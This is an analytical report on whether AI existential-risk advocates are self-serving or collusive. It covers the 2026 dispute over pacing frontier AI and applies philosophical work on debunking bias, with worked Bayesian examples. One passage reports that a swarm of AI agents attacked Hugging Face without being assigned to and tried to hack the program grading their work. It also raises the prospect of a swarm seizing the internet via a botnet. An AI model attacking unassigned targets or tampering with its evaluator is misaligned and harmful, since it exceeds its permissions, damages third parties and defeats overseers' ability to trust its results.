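# The Charge That Existential-Risk Researchers Are Self-Serving or Collusive, and How to Judge It

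## What the charge says and against whom it is made

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in a 2002 paper. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The worry about AI is roughly that a system that rivals people at every kind of task could help build a more capable successor, which could do the same in turn. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could continue until humans share the world with something they cannot overpower and whose aims differ from theirs.

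The field that studies existential risk is small. Philosophers and scientists at Oxford and Cambridge set up early research centres. Much of the current work on AI risk takes place at nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and METR, which tests what AI models can do, and inside the companies that build the models. This report calls researchers and campaigners who argue that existential risk deserves high priority "risk advocates". Their critics dispute that priority, many of them by accusing the advocates of bias.

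Much of the early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. If the aim is to help as many people as possible, and people in later centuries count, then a small reduction in the chance of extinction can look better than almost anything else a donor could fund. This reasoning led to grants, jobs and friendships, which critics often point to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, for example, focuses on Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known grant-maker, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, who is the sister of its chief executive. Other risk advocates have no such ties.

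The bias charge is that risk advocates believe or say what they do because of money, status, power or shared blind spots. It became a regular part of public debate in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and so did executives of the companies building AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork".

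His question applies to some signers much more than others. A chief executive with shares to sell, a researcher on a grant from an effective altruist donor and a tenured professor with neither can all sign the same one-sentence statement. Proof that the executive exaggerates would be very weak evidence that the professor does.

### Five claims

The bluntest version of the charge is that the speakers do not believe what they say, or believe it much less strongly than they claim, and say it for profit. Their warnings could increase sales, since a technology that might end the world sounds like one no business can ignore ("Doomsaying is great marketing", Calo wrote). The warnings could also lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms that lawmakers wanted to restrain, for instance because only a rich company can afford to comply. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely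 set out this claim in The Obsolete Newsletter late in 2024 in order to dispute it. He wrote that critics on the left had made it popular and that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had since taken it up.

Lovely also tested the claim that fear of extinction serves Big Tech. If it does, the heads of the big technology companies should be spreading it. He went through their public remarks and found that Elon Musk was the only serving head to call AI an existential risk outright. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had judged fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, had compared the technology to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign. It is much weaker evidence against a narrower suspicion about the few laboratories that sell the most advanced models, because Lovely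 also records that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned of extinction.

Accusing someone of motivated reasoning grants that they are sincere but holds that they weighed the evidence to reach a conclusion they wanted, usually without noticing. Calo counts some of the 2023 signers among his friends and thinks most of them are truly worried, but he also thinks market forces play a part. He argues that an AI company gives up far less by discussing a hypothetical catastrophe than by dealing with the errors, surveillance and job losses its products already cause, and that its scientists gain standing if the public thinks they handle something that could end the world. Yet he closes by warning against "pretending" that AI poses an existential threat, a word that implies insincerity. Critics often shift between alleging motivated reasoning and alleging insincerity.

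Both claims differ from pointing out a conflict of interest. Someone has a conflict of interest if they gain when a judgement comes out one way, whether or not the gain changes the judgement. A list of shareholders can show that a conflict exists, but not what effect it had on anyone's thinking.

Saying that extinction talk distracts from present harms is also not a charge of bias. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers including a Google vice president, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that regulators and academics have finite attention, and that surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers need it more than rogue superintelligence does. Even disinterested people who warn of extinction in good faith could distract from those harms. The complaint becomes a charge of bias only when somebody adds, as Calo does, that the distraction suits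 the speaker.

A selection effect is agreement that arises because people who already agreed joined a group, or because an employer or funder picked them. It doesn't require distorted thinking in any individual. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something close to a selection effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because it was known for some responsible practice. He presents this as a success because rival companies then copied the practice to compete for staff. But a company that attracts worried people will have a worried workforce whatever the evidence shows. Critics on the right make the same argument about funding. Dossier, a partisan newsletter, describes a "mutually credentialed" circle funded by effective altruist donors.

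A group has a shared blind spot when its members make the same error because they have the same training, sources or assumptions. Richards and three colleagues think they have found one in discussions of AI risk, where people often assume that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They answer that biology gives no such rule, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to cause a mass extinction whose victims included many species more intelligent than plants. If Richards and colleagues are right, a group of computer scientists could all make this mistake, but a biologist would catch it.

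Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a political version of the charge from the left. It concerns two open letters from July 2026. In the first, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others called for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. In the second, four days later, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. The article argues that both groups of signers, despite their apparent opposition, take for granted that private companies will go on building and owning the technology, and that the link between them "requires no secret agreement".

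The charge of covert coordination alleges a secret agreement. Its older form, which Lovely also reports, is that Big Tech invented the extinction story to cover up the failings of its products. In 2026 "cartel" became the favoured word for the alleged coordination.

| Claim | What one would expect to observe if it were true | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Speakers rate the danger much lower in private than in public; warnings come when they help sales or lobbying and stop when they become costly | The same fear in private papers, or at real cost to the speaker |
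| Motivated reasoning | Private and public views match, but belief rises with the speaker's stake, and unwelcome evidence gets harsher scrutiny | Belief that came before the stake, or that survives when the stake reverses |
| Selection | People hold the belief before they arrive and change little afterwards; employers and funders favour believers | People whom nobody chose for their views come to agree after studying the question |
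| Shared blind spots | Members make the same mistakes in the same direction; outsiders with other training find the same faulty premise | Scattered errors; separate methods that give similar answers |
| Covert coordination | Messages, meetings or payments that align what members say; penalties for those who break ranks | Open quarrels over policy; no trace of an agreement after a thorough search |

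Several of these can be true at once. For example, a funder can select believers who also share a blind spot. Insincerity and motivated reasoning, however, are competing explanations of the same warning, because one says the speaker doesn't believe it and the other says she believes it for bad reasons. Suppose an executive says there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone. If she is insincere, she privately thinks the chance is far lower. If her reasoning is motivated, she does think it is one in ten, but would think something else if she had no shares in the company. Evidence for one explanation is therefore generally evidence against the other. A diary expressing the same fear would all but refute insincerity, but it would be compatible with motivated reasoning. A leaked message mocking the idea would all but refute motivated reasoning and be compatible with insincerity. Both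 explanations can still be true of different people, or of one person in different years. But a critic who accuses the executive of lying, and is then shown proof that she means what she says, cannot fairly keep making that accusation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi in October 2026 that AI companies discourage their current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried keep resigning in order to speak. A company that used warnings of extinction as advertising would be unlikely to discourage the people best placed to give them. This is some evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing, though a company might want to choose who delivers a frightening message and when. It is almost no evidence against the charge of motivated reasoning.

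### The dispute over pacing, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest at the AI race. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them, and had tried to hack the program that was grading their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

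His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to immediately and unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He did not ask for a halt to training. He expected criticism, recalling that earlier warnings had led people to accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

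The second step was delicate because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Amodei's competitors agreed with him within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes both men and adds that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the "right path forward" in the essay.

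The White House met all this with suspicion. David Sacks, its lead adviser on AI, told the companies to go ahead and pace themselves, and wondered whether their motives were "purely altruistic". The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* relays his remarks from CNBC. Vance, by now vice president, accepted that AI carries risks but felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", which struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* points out that he did not name any company or explain what the companies stood to gain. On 14 September President Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy".

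Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, a question that Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reads as a jab at their business sense. The question is hard to reconcile with Vance's remark, because a Trojan horse benefits whoever built it. If strong regulation would ruin these companies, asking for it goes against their interests, and self-interest explains the request poorly. If the rules would protect them, there is no danger of bankruptcy. The economist George Stigler gave one answer to Trump's question half a century ago, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies his theory to Amodei. But Stigler described a tendency, and whether it holds here depends on what the rules, which nobody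 had drafted in September, would say and who would bear their cost.

Commentators who dislike the White House also had doubts. The thesis of Albergotti's (2026) column is its title, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm from AI more likely, but objected to hearing this from a man whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was willing to suppose that the concern was genuine, and his argument about who should control the pace of AI depends only on the conflict of interest. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* raised the more practical objection that no company backing the plan had yet named a model whose release it would delay because of it. However, Anthropic had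 already paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among the chief rivals to slow down leaves subscribers with less for their money, though they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the posts of the same day as the acceptance. They also cite the July statement by laboratory employees.

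This lawsuit is the nearest thing to a formal test of the coordination claim, but its version of the claim differs from the popular one in two ways. First, the evidence that Huamani describes is public: an essay, some posts and an open letter. These may or may not amount to an agreement in law, but if they do, it is not a secret one, and four executives who read about the same incident could have written much the same things without any pact. Second, the plaintiffs' side does not treat the danger as invented. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

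Competition officials, past and present, were skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because it is already legal. Such cooperation includes joint testing and sharing threat reports. But an agreement to slow innovation is close to the core of what competition law prohibits, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins, which Legal 500 cites. Asking for an exemption reveals little about motive, since a company would ask for one if it wanted a cartel, but also if it feared the technology and expected to lose its place by slowing down alone.

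The American Conservative published the fullest version of the "cartel" charge in October. The article grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that the established companies benefit, because start-ups could not afford to comply. It also alleges that the evaluators are not independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the article, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, a billion dollars over five years. If those details are right, they show ties and a conflict of interest, but not that anyone secretly agreed on what to say.

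Events since then have not followed party lines. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation with leading AI companies, including some that the subscribers were suing for allegedly agreeing on voluntary standards. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. In the lawsuit, SpaceXAI tried to move the claims against it into private arbitration, and on 27 October the subscribers urged the judge to refuse (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). As of 19 November the court had not decided whether there was an unlawful agreement.

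## Arguments about when a speaker's motive counts against a claim

If the court finds that the four companies made an unlawful agreement, that would tell us something about the executives but leave open whether AI could kill everyone. How much a discovery about a speaker should change our view of his claim depends on whether he offered an argument for it or only his word.

An argument consists of reasons that a listener can check. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the speaker's motive makes no difference. With testimony, the listener has to take the speaker's word, so it is worth only as much as the speaker's knowledge and honesty. Most warnings about AI contain both argument and testimony. When Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies should therefore slow down, anyone could judge whether the conclusion followed. But outsiders had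 few ways to check the premise, because the companies make most of the measurements themselves.

Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis ridiculed a common form of it in a 1941 essay that he later expanded. His invented character Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father say that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. His mother tells his father that he says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes that he will never need to refute anyone, since he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism". A reader's comment beneath A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a passage in which he adds that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes. Lewis thought that every belief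 has causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. On that view, an executive's shares and a good argument could both be causes of his fear of AI.

Lewis wanted people to show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. If a man believes he has a large bank balance and a friend suspects wishful thinking, the friend has to check the accounts, because studying the man's psychology won't show whether he is right. The man's wish to be rich becomes relevant only if the sums turn out wrong.

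This works for bank accounts because the friend can do the arithmetic, but few people can do the equivalent check for AI. To judge whether a system far more capable than people, trained with today's methods, would have the aims its makers intended, a reader would have to follow a technical literature in which specialists disagree. Readers who cannot do that have to decide whom to trust, so the speaker's motives become relevant. Motives matter a little even to a reader who can follow every step, because a speaker who wants a particular conclusion may leave out the arguments against it, and the reader can't check arguments that were left out.

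Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building AI more capable than people. On the website for their book about the danger, under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answer much as Lewis does. They write that whether chief executives can raise more money by talking about danger has some bearing on how far to trust them, but hardly any on how a very intelligent machine would behave. Learning that requires looking at the technology. They don't object to cynicism about executives, but they find it strange to conclude from "the heads of these labs are liars" that AI could not be a severe threat.

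That is a sound reply to anyone who treats a motive as a refutation. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on testimony. They cite a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers, and they mention that they were warning people years before the companies existed. A footnote adds Lina Khan, who in 2023, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15%. A reader who gives this testimony weight needs to know whether these people have motives of their own and whether they reached their views independently.

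### How much a warning is worth

Suppose a reader, before hearing from any expert, thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is large. This is her prior. (All figures here are imaginary.) In 1,000 cases like hers, the risk would be large in 100 and not in the other 900.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is large, and she consults a disinterested expert, who gains nothing either way. He would warn her with probability 0.8 if the risk were large and 0.2 if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, he would warn correctly in 80 of the 100 where the risk is large and mistakenly in 180 of the other 900. About 31% of his 260 warnings would be right, so if he warns her, she should raise her estimate from 10% to 31%. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here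 it is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. If it were 1, the warning would be worthless, because he would be just as likely to give it either way.

An interested expert might have a company that sells more when people think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He might warn with probability 0.95 if the risk were large and 0.75 if it were not. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them with a large risk, he would give 95 correct warnings and 675 mistaken ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.27, so his warning should raise the reader's estimate that the risk is large only from 10% to about 12%.

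If the reader started at 10% and took this man for a disinterested expert, his warning will have moved her up to 31%. When she learns of his interest, she should come back down to 12%. She has no reason to go below 10%, because proof of his bias removes most of what his warning added but is not evidence that AI is safe.

The exception is an expert who is more likely to warn when the risk is small, because then the warning is evidence of safety. A company that advertised imaginary dangers and hid real ones might behave this way. If its executive warned with probability 0.3 when the risk was large and 0.75 when it was small, his warning should lower a reader's probability that the risk is large from 10% to about 4%. But a critic who argues this way needs evidence of concealment as well as greed.

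The interested expert is more informative when he stays silent. Because he warns so readily, he would say nothing in only 5 of the 100 dangerous cases but in 225 of the 900 others, so his silence should lower the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. In general, an interested witness is most informative when he says something we would not expect from his interest.

If the reader took her 10% prior partly from newspaper articles that quoted the same expert, she has to correct that figure too. But if she has worked through an argument for the danger and found it good, she can keep whatever confidence it gave her. Learning about the expert's shares should reduce only the confidence that she based on his word.

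More than one expert has warned about AI. The table shows the reader's estimate when she hears a second disinterested expert, and when somebody else chooses which expert she hears.

| What the reader hears | Probability if the risk is large | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disinterested expert warns | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 31% |
| One interested expert warns | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 12% |
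| Two disinterested experts warn, each judging independently | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 64% |
| Two disinterested experts warn, but one always copies the other | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 31% |
| Two disinterested experts warn, and one copies the other half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 40% |
| A campaigner asks ten disinterested experts and presents one who warns | nearly 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 11% |

A shared blind spot has the same effect as copying, because a reader who thinks she has two witnesses has little more than one. In the worst case, her confidence should be 31% rather than 64%. If Richards and colleagues are right that it is a mistake to expect intelligent species to wipe out less intelligent ones, and if many of those who signed the 2023 statement made that mistake, then hundreds of signatures are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate judgements. They are still some evidence, since even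 31% is well above the reader's prior.

The last row of the table shows a selection effect. The philosopher Ballantyne (2015) points out in a note to *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that a wise juror knows a lawyer will look for experts who support her own side, and may discount what an expert says without thinking him biased. A campaigner who can choose among ten experts will almost certainly find one who warns if the risk is large, but she will also find one 89% of the time if it isn't. So a warning from an honest, disinterested expert she has picked is slightly weaker evidence than one from the interested expert in the second row. A funder who supports only people worried about AI creates the same problem for anyone who meets only those people. A reader can correct for this by finding out how many experts there were to choose from and what the others thought.

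### Four ways to establish that an opponent is biased

The example stipulates who is biased, but in a real dispute somebody has to show it, and Ballantyne examines how. He calls it "debunking" when someone discounts what a person says by attributing a bias to them. He defines a bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on some question, so a biased person runs a higher risk of error but may still be right.

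His main concern is disagreement between peers, people who are about equally informed and equally able. If a peer disagrees with me, that is some evidence that I have made a mistake. Philosophers who argue about how much evidence it is include conciliationists, who think I should always become less confident, and their opponents, who think I may sometimes stand firm. Both camps agree that I can discount the disagreement if I have good reason to think my peer biased, but it is hard to say what counts as a good reason.

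People who use what Ballantyne calls dogmatic dismissal start from their own opinion and infer that anyone who disagrees is wrong. If the opponent is clever, has seen the same evidence and hasn't merely slipped, they conclude that he must be biased. Anyone could reason this way about anyone, including people who know far more than they do, and nobody who did would ever have to change their mind. Applied to AI, the argument would be that machines obviously cannot kill everyone, so the people who signed the 2023 statement, who know the field, must have signed for money or out of vanity. Calo's word "pretending" comes close to this, because it assumes there is no threat. His point that a company loses little by discussing a hypothetical catastrophe is much better, because someone who took extinction seriously could accept it.

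David Christensen, a conciliationist, has proposed an independence condition that rules out dogmatic dismissal. Under this condition, the reason for calling an opponent biased must not rest on the disputed view itself. He imagines a contest for high-school musicians. A woman in the audience is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside her thinks the opposite. Then she finds out that he is Aksel's father. She may now discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their own children, which she would believe whoever had played better. She may not discount it on the ground that Kirsten was better. Critics of risk advocates can similarly ask themselves whether they would still call an advocate biased if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong.

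Ballantyne's second method is to show that the opponent has failed to respond to compelling evidence. In an example he takes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, some clever members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space. That evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, so something other than evidence must explain their belief. Ballantyne accepts the method but thinks it has limited use, because most disputes that people care about lack evidence that strong. The dispute over the overall risk of extinction from AI is surely one of them, since it concerns an event that has never happened and a technology that is still changing. The method could work against narrower claims. If a risk advocate knew of clear biological counterexamples and still asserted that intelligent species always eliminate less intelligent ones, a critic could fairly suspect a bias on that point.

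Most critics of risk advocates attribute a biasing factor to them, the method illustrated by the case of Aksel's father. The accuser needs reason to think that some factor tends to distort judgements on the question, that it is present in this person, and that nothing known about the person counteracts it. Ballantyne calls a counteracting influence an "enlightening" factor. If Aksel's father is a professional judge of school music contests, specially trained to avoid favouritism, then the fact that he is the father is no longer enough to show that he is biased. Ballantyne adds that the accuser must have searched adequately for enlightening factors, since anyone can remain ignorant of them by not looking.

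It is easy to establish that the factor is present in an AI executive's case, because he owns shares. It is much harder to show that it distorts his judgement in the alleged direction. A father tends to overrate his child's school concert, but an executive might exaggerate the danger of AI to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation and lawsuits. In September, Trump and Vance disagreed about whether the rules that AI companies were asking for would ruin the companies or protect them. Without evidence about the direction of the distortion, the shares are a reason for caution about anything the executive says on the subject, including any reassurance. The likely direction is clearer for researchers, since someone whose salary comes from a grant to study extinction has an interest in extinction remaining a live possibility. But there might also be enlightening factors, such as a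 permanent university post that the researcher would keep after a change of mind, or a habit of publishing forecasts that others can score. A critic who mentions the grant should look for these too.

Motives other than money could also distort judgement. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, starts from John Stuart Mill's remark that the same causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or Confucian in Peking. An accidental origin is not a defect in itself. Someone who happens to pick up a reliable history book while waiting in a bookshop for a friend acquires her new beliefs by luck, but they are none the worse for it. Joshi worries instead about beliefs that serve to show other people that one is on their side. He expects to find them where being wrong does the individual almost no harm, where others watch what she believes, and where the evidence is too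 complicated to check easily. His example is Susan, a voter who dismisses climate change. The wrong climate policy could do society enormous harm, but Susan's opinion has almost no effect on the policy, whereas she could lose friends and work by disagreeing with the people around her.

A young researcher whose friends and colleagues all fear AI could be in the same position as Susan. Her opinion will barely change the odds of extinction, it may well affect whom she works with, and she can't easily check it. The comparison is weaker if she has given up a career or her savings because of what she believes, since being wrong would then have harmed her. Social pressure can also favour reassurance, as it may at AI companies if Mowshowitz is right that they discourage their employees from talking about extinction. Joshi calls his argument a partial debunker, meaning that people in these conditions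 should become less confident but need not conclude the opposite.

The last of Ballantyne's methods is to clear oneself of bias and conclude that, since one side must be biased, it must be the other. He cites an unusually frank example from the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he believes he has more self-knowledge than many academics he knows and can therefore discount some of their disagreement. Ballantyne objects that people generally see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and that biased thinking feels just like any other thinking. He compares this to a pilot above 10,000 feet who may be short of oxygen, which ruins judgement while leaving her feeling lucid. If she knows this, she needs an oxygen gauge to restore her confidence in her fuel calculation, because going over it again won't help.

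A critic who says he can judge AI neutrally because he owns no AI shares has ruled out only one motive. Yudkowsky and Soares also rule out only one when they describe themselves as having had "zero corporate incentives", because their nonprofit would still lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

Ballantyne concludes that people can debunk their opponents less often than they would like, so disagreement should lower their confidence more than they suppose. In the worked example, a critic who cannot show that the disinterested expert is biased has no right to treat him like the interested one, and must accept that his warning is worth 31%. Ballantyne also suggests that people should sometimes step aside and let someone else decide, as deans and journal editors do when they have a conflict of interest. Letting outside evaluators test a company's models is a step in that direction,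 provided the evaluators are independent of the company.

### Why a charge of bias provokes a countercharge

People accused of bias usually reply that their accuser is biased. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, offers an explanation that doesn't require either side to be unreasonable. He holds that an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a judge, whose wrong verdicts need not be biased if they come from occasional misjudgements or faulty evidence. But he is biased if he departs from the norm because he thinks that defendants of one race are probably guilty, since his errors then form a pattern.

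Nobody can see that someone's errors lean in one direction without some view of where the correct answers lie. This is why Kelly thinks that attributions of bias have a "perspectival character". Suppose Anna believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and Ben, who is equally well informed, believes the chance is one in ten thousand. If Anna is right, Ben has repeatedly underestimated the evidence for the risk, and if Ben is right, Anna has repeatedly overestimated it. Each can therefore conclude that the other is biased simply by trusting their own estimate. When Ben tells Anna that she is biased, she sees his accusation as another error in the same direction, which makes him seem more biased to her.

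Both accusations violate Christensen's independence condition, because Anna and Ben each rely on the estimate they disagree about. A bystander with no opinion about AI who hears them learns little more than that they disagree. Long public quarrels should produce many sincere accusations of this sort. To tell the bystander something new, Ben would have to give a reason that doesn't depend on his estimate, such as a payment Anna hadn't disclosed.

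Kelly also claims that someone who is in fact unbiased is generally better placed to stand firm against disagreement than someone who is biased. He suspects that people with accurate views on a subject also tend to be better at choosing which people and sources to trust, so their views improve further, while people with biased views choose bad sources and their views get worse. Jonathan Matheson criticised both this claim and Kelly's account of how attributions of bias work in disagreements, and Kelly defended both in *Bias Defended* (2024). Even if Kelly is right, his claim gives little practical help to Anna and Ben. Each of them feels like the unbiased one, and a reliable person with no evidence of their reliability seems to have no better reason to stand firm than an unreliable person does.

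Other objections target Kelly's definition of bias as a systematic departure from a correct standard. Some people make the same mistake in long division every time, or always mispronounce the same word, yet hardly anyone would call these errors biases. Kelly's defence against counterexamples relies partly on distinguishing a critical sense of "bias" from a neutral one, as when a coin is biased towards heads. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a neutral sense and denies that it helps Kelly here. The dispute matters for the charge against risk advocates because to say they share a blind spot is to accuse them of systematic error, which needs no motive. A group that always used the same faulty method for extrapolating AI progress would count as biased on Kelly's definition, but most people would just call it wrong, and would take a critic who called it biased to mean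 something worse.

Gabbrielle Johnson objects that bias has to do with underdetermination, where the evidence leaves several answers open and something else has to settle the question. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias do not fit that description. A biased referee, for instance, can have a clear view of the foul. But forecasts about AI do seem to fit Johnson's description, because the evidence leaves so much open that background assumptions decide a great deal. Critics also have to rely on assumptions of their own. In the same reply, Kelly acknowledges in answer to Daniel Greco that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

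Kelly also thinks that a whole can be biased even if none of its parts is, an idea that applies to selection effects. He defends this view in *Bias Defended* against the psychologist Jared Celniker and Ballantyne, who are otherwise largely enthusiastic about his theory in *Psychological Reflections in the Philosopher's Mirror* (2024). For example, every member of an expert panel might have weighed the evidence fairly, but the organiser might have invited only those who came out worried. It would then be a mistake to treat the panel as representative, even though it would be unfair to call any of its members biased.

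### When it helps to point out a bias

In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives practical reasons for distrusting most accusations of bias. (He has also warned about AI, but readers can check his argument for themselves.) He observes that anyone can find a bias on either side of any question. People might favour colonies on the moon because they grew up with science fiction or because Boeing wants the contracts, and might oppose them because of an innate preference for forests and grasslands. Some supposed biases are only new names for the opinion they are meant to explain. Saying that people want to regulate technology companies because of "anti-tech populism" may only repeat that they want to regulate them. The same goes for explaining a fear of AI by "doomerism".

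Alexander also notes that the person with the biggest stake often knows the most. A teacher has more to gain than a plumber from a debate about teachers' pay, but she also knows more about teaching. If King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be absurd to trust the king more because he is less affected. Yet if a scientist and a tobacco executive debate whether cigarettes are dangerous, most people would discount the executive. Alexander admits that he has no principle for sorting these cases. A reader who writes as Jiro proposed part of one. The harm to the people expelled is relevant to whether to expel them, because that question is about whose interests count, while the danger of cigarettes is a question of fact whose answer doesn't depend on who would suffer from it. On that distinction, a stake should count against a speaker when he estimates how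 likely extinction is, and much less when he says how bad it would be. A researcher inside an AI company is still a difficult case, because he has both a financial stake and access to the models that outsiders lack.

Alexander nevertheless thinks it is fair to point out a bias in certain cases, such as when the information is surprising. Learning that a drug's maker also ran the study that proved it works may change a reader's mind, whereas a straight man already knows that he is straight. By this standard, it is nearly pointless to announce that the head of an AI company has a financial interest in AI, because readers who know this will already have discounted his warning. The American Conservative's allegation about METR and Open Philanthropy meets the standard better, because many people who rely on METR's tests would not have known of such a tie, though it would not surprise people within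 effective altruism.

Alexander also allows bias arguments that are quantified. If 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats, he writes, that goes beyond naming one bias for each side. A critic of risk advocates could count how many signers of a statement own shares in AI companies, or what proportion of a research field's money comes from a single donor. Such figures would improve on anecdotes, but they would measure how common a stake is, not how much it changes what people say. If the interested expert in the worked example instead warned with probability 0.9 when the risk was large and 0.4 when it was not, his likelihood ratio would be 2.25, and his warning would raise the reader's estimate to 20%, well above the 12% she reached before. Estimating those probabilities would require examining how often people with a similar stake had raised false alarms. A lopsided percentage can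 also have an innocent explanation, as it does when nearly all geologists think that the earth is round.

Alexander also requires that a less biased source exist. A reader who distrusts drug companies can turn to studies by laboratories with no ties to them, but one who distrusts all economists because they are "biased towards capitalism" has no such alternative. Less conflicted sources do exist for the general arguments about AI. Some of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement had neither shares in AI companies nor grants from effective altruists, and other scientists without such ties reject the warnings. There are far fewer such sources for facts about the newest models, because outsiders see only what the companies let them see. A source may also be free of one tie but have another. If the allegation about METR is true, METR's distance from the companies' money makes it a better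 source on whether the companies exaggerate for profit, but not on whether effective altruists share a blind spot.

A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggested that people who suspect someone of bias should name a specific fact the bias may have led that person to miss, and say where to find it. Richards and colleagues did roughly this when they cited the Late Devonian extinction in reply to computer scientists. A risk advocate can look up the extinction and decide whether it damages her argument, which she could not do if they had only told her that computer scientists know too little biology.

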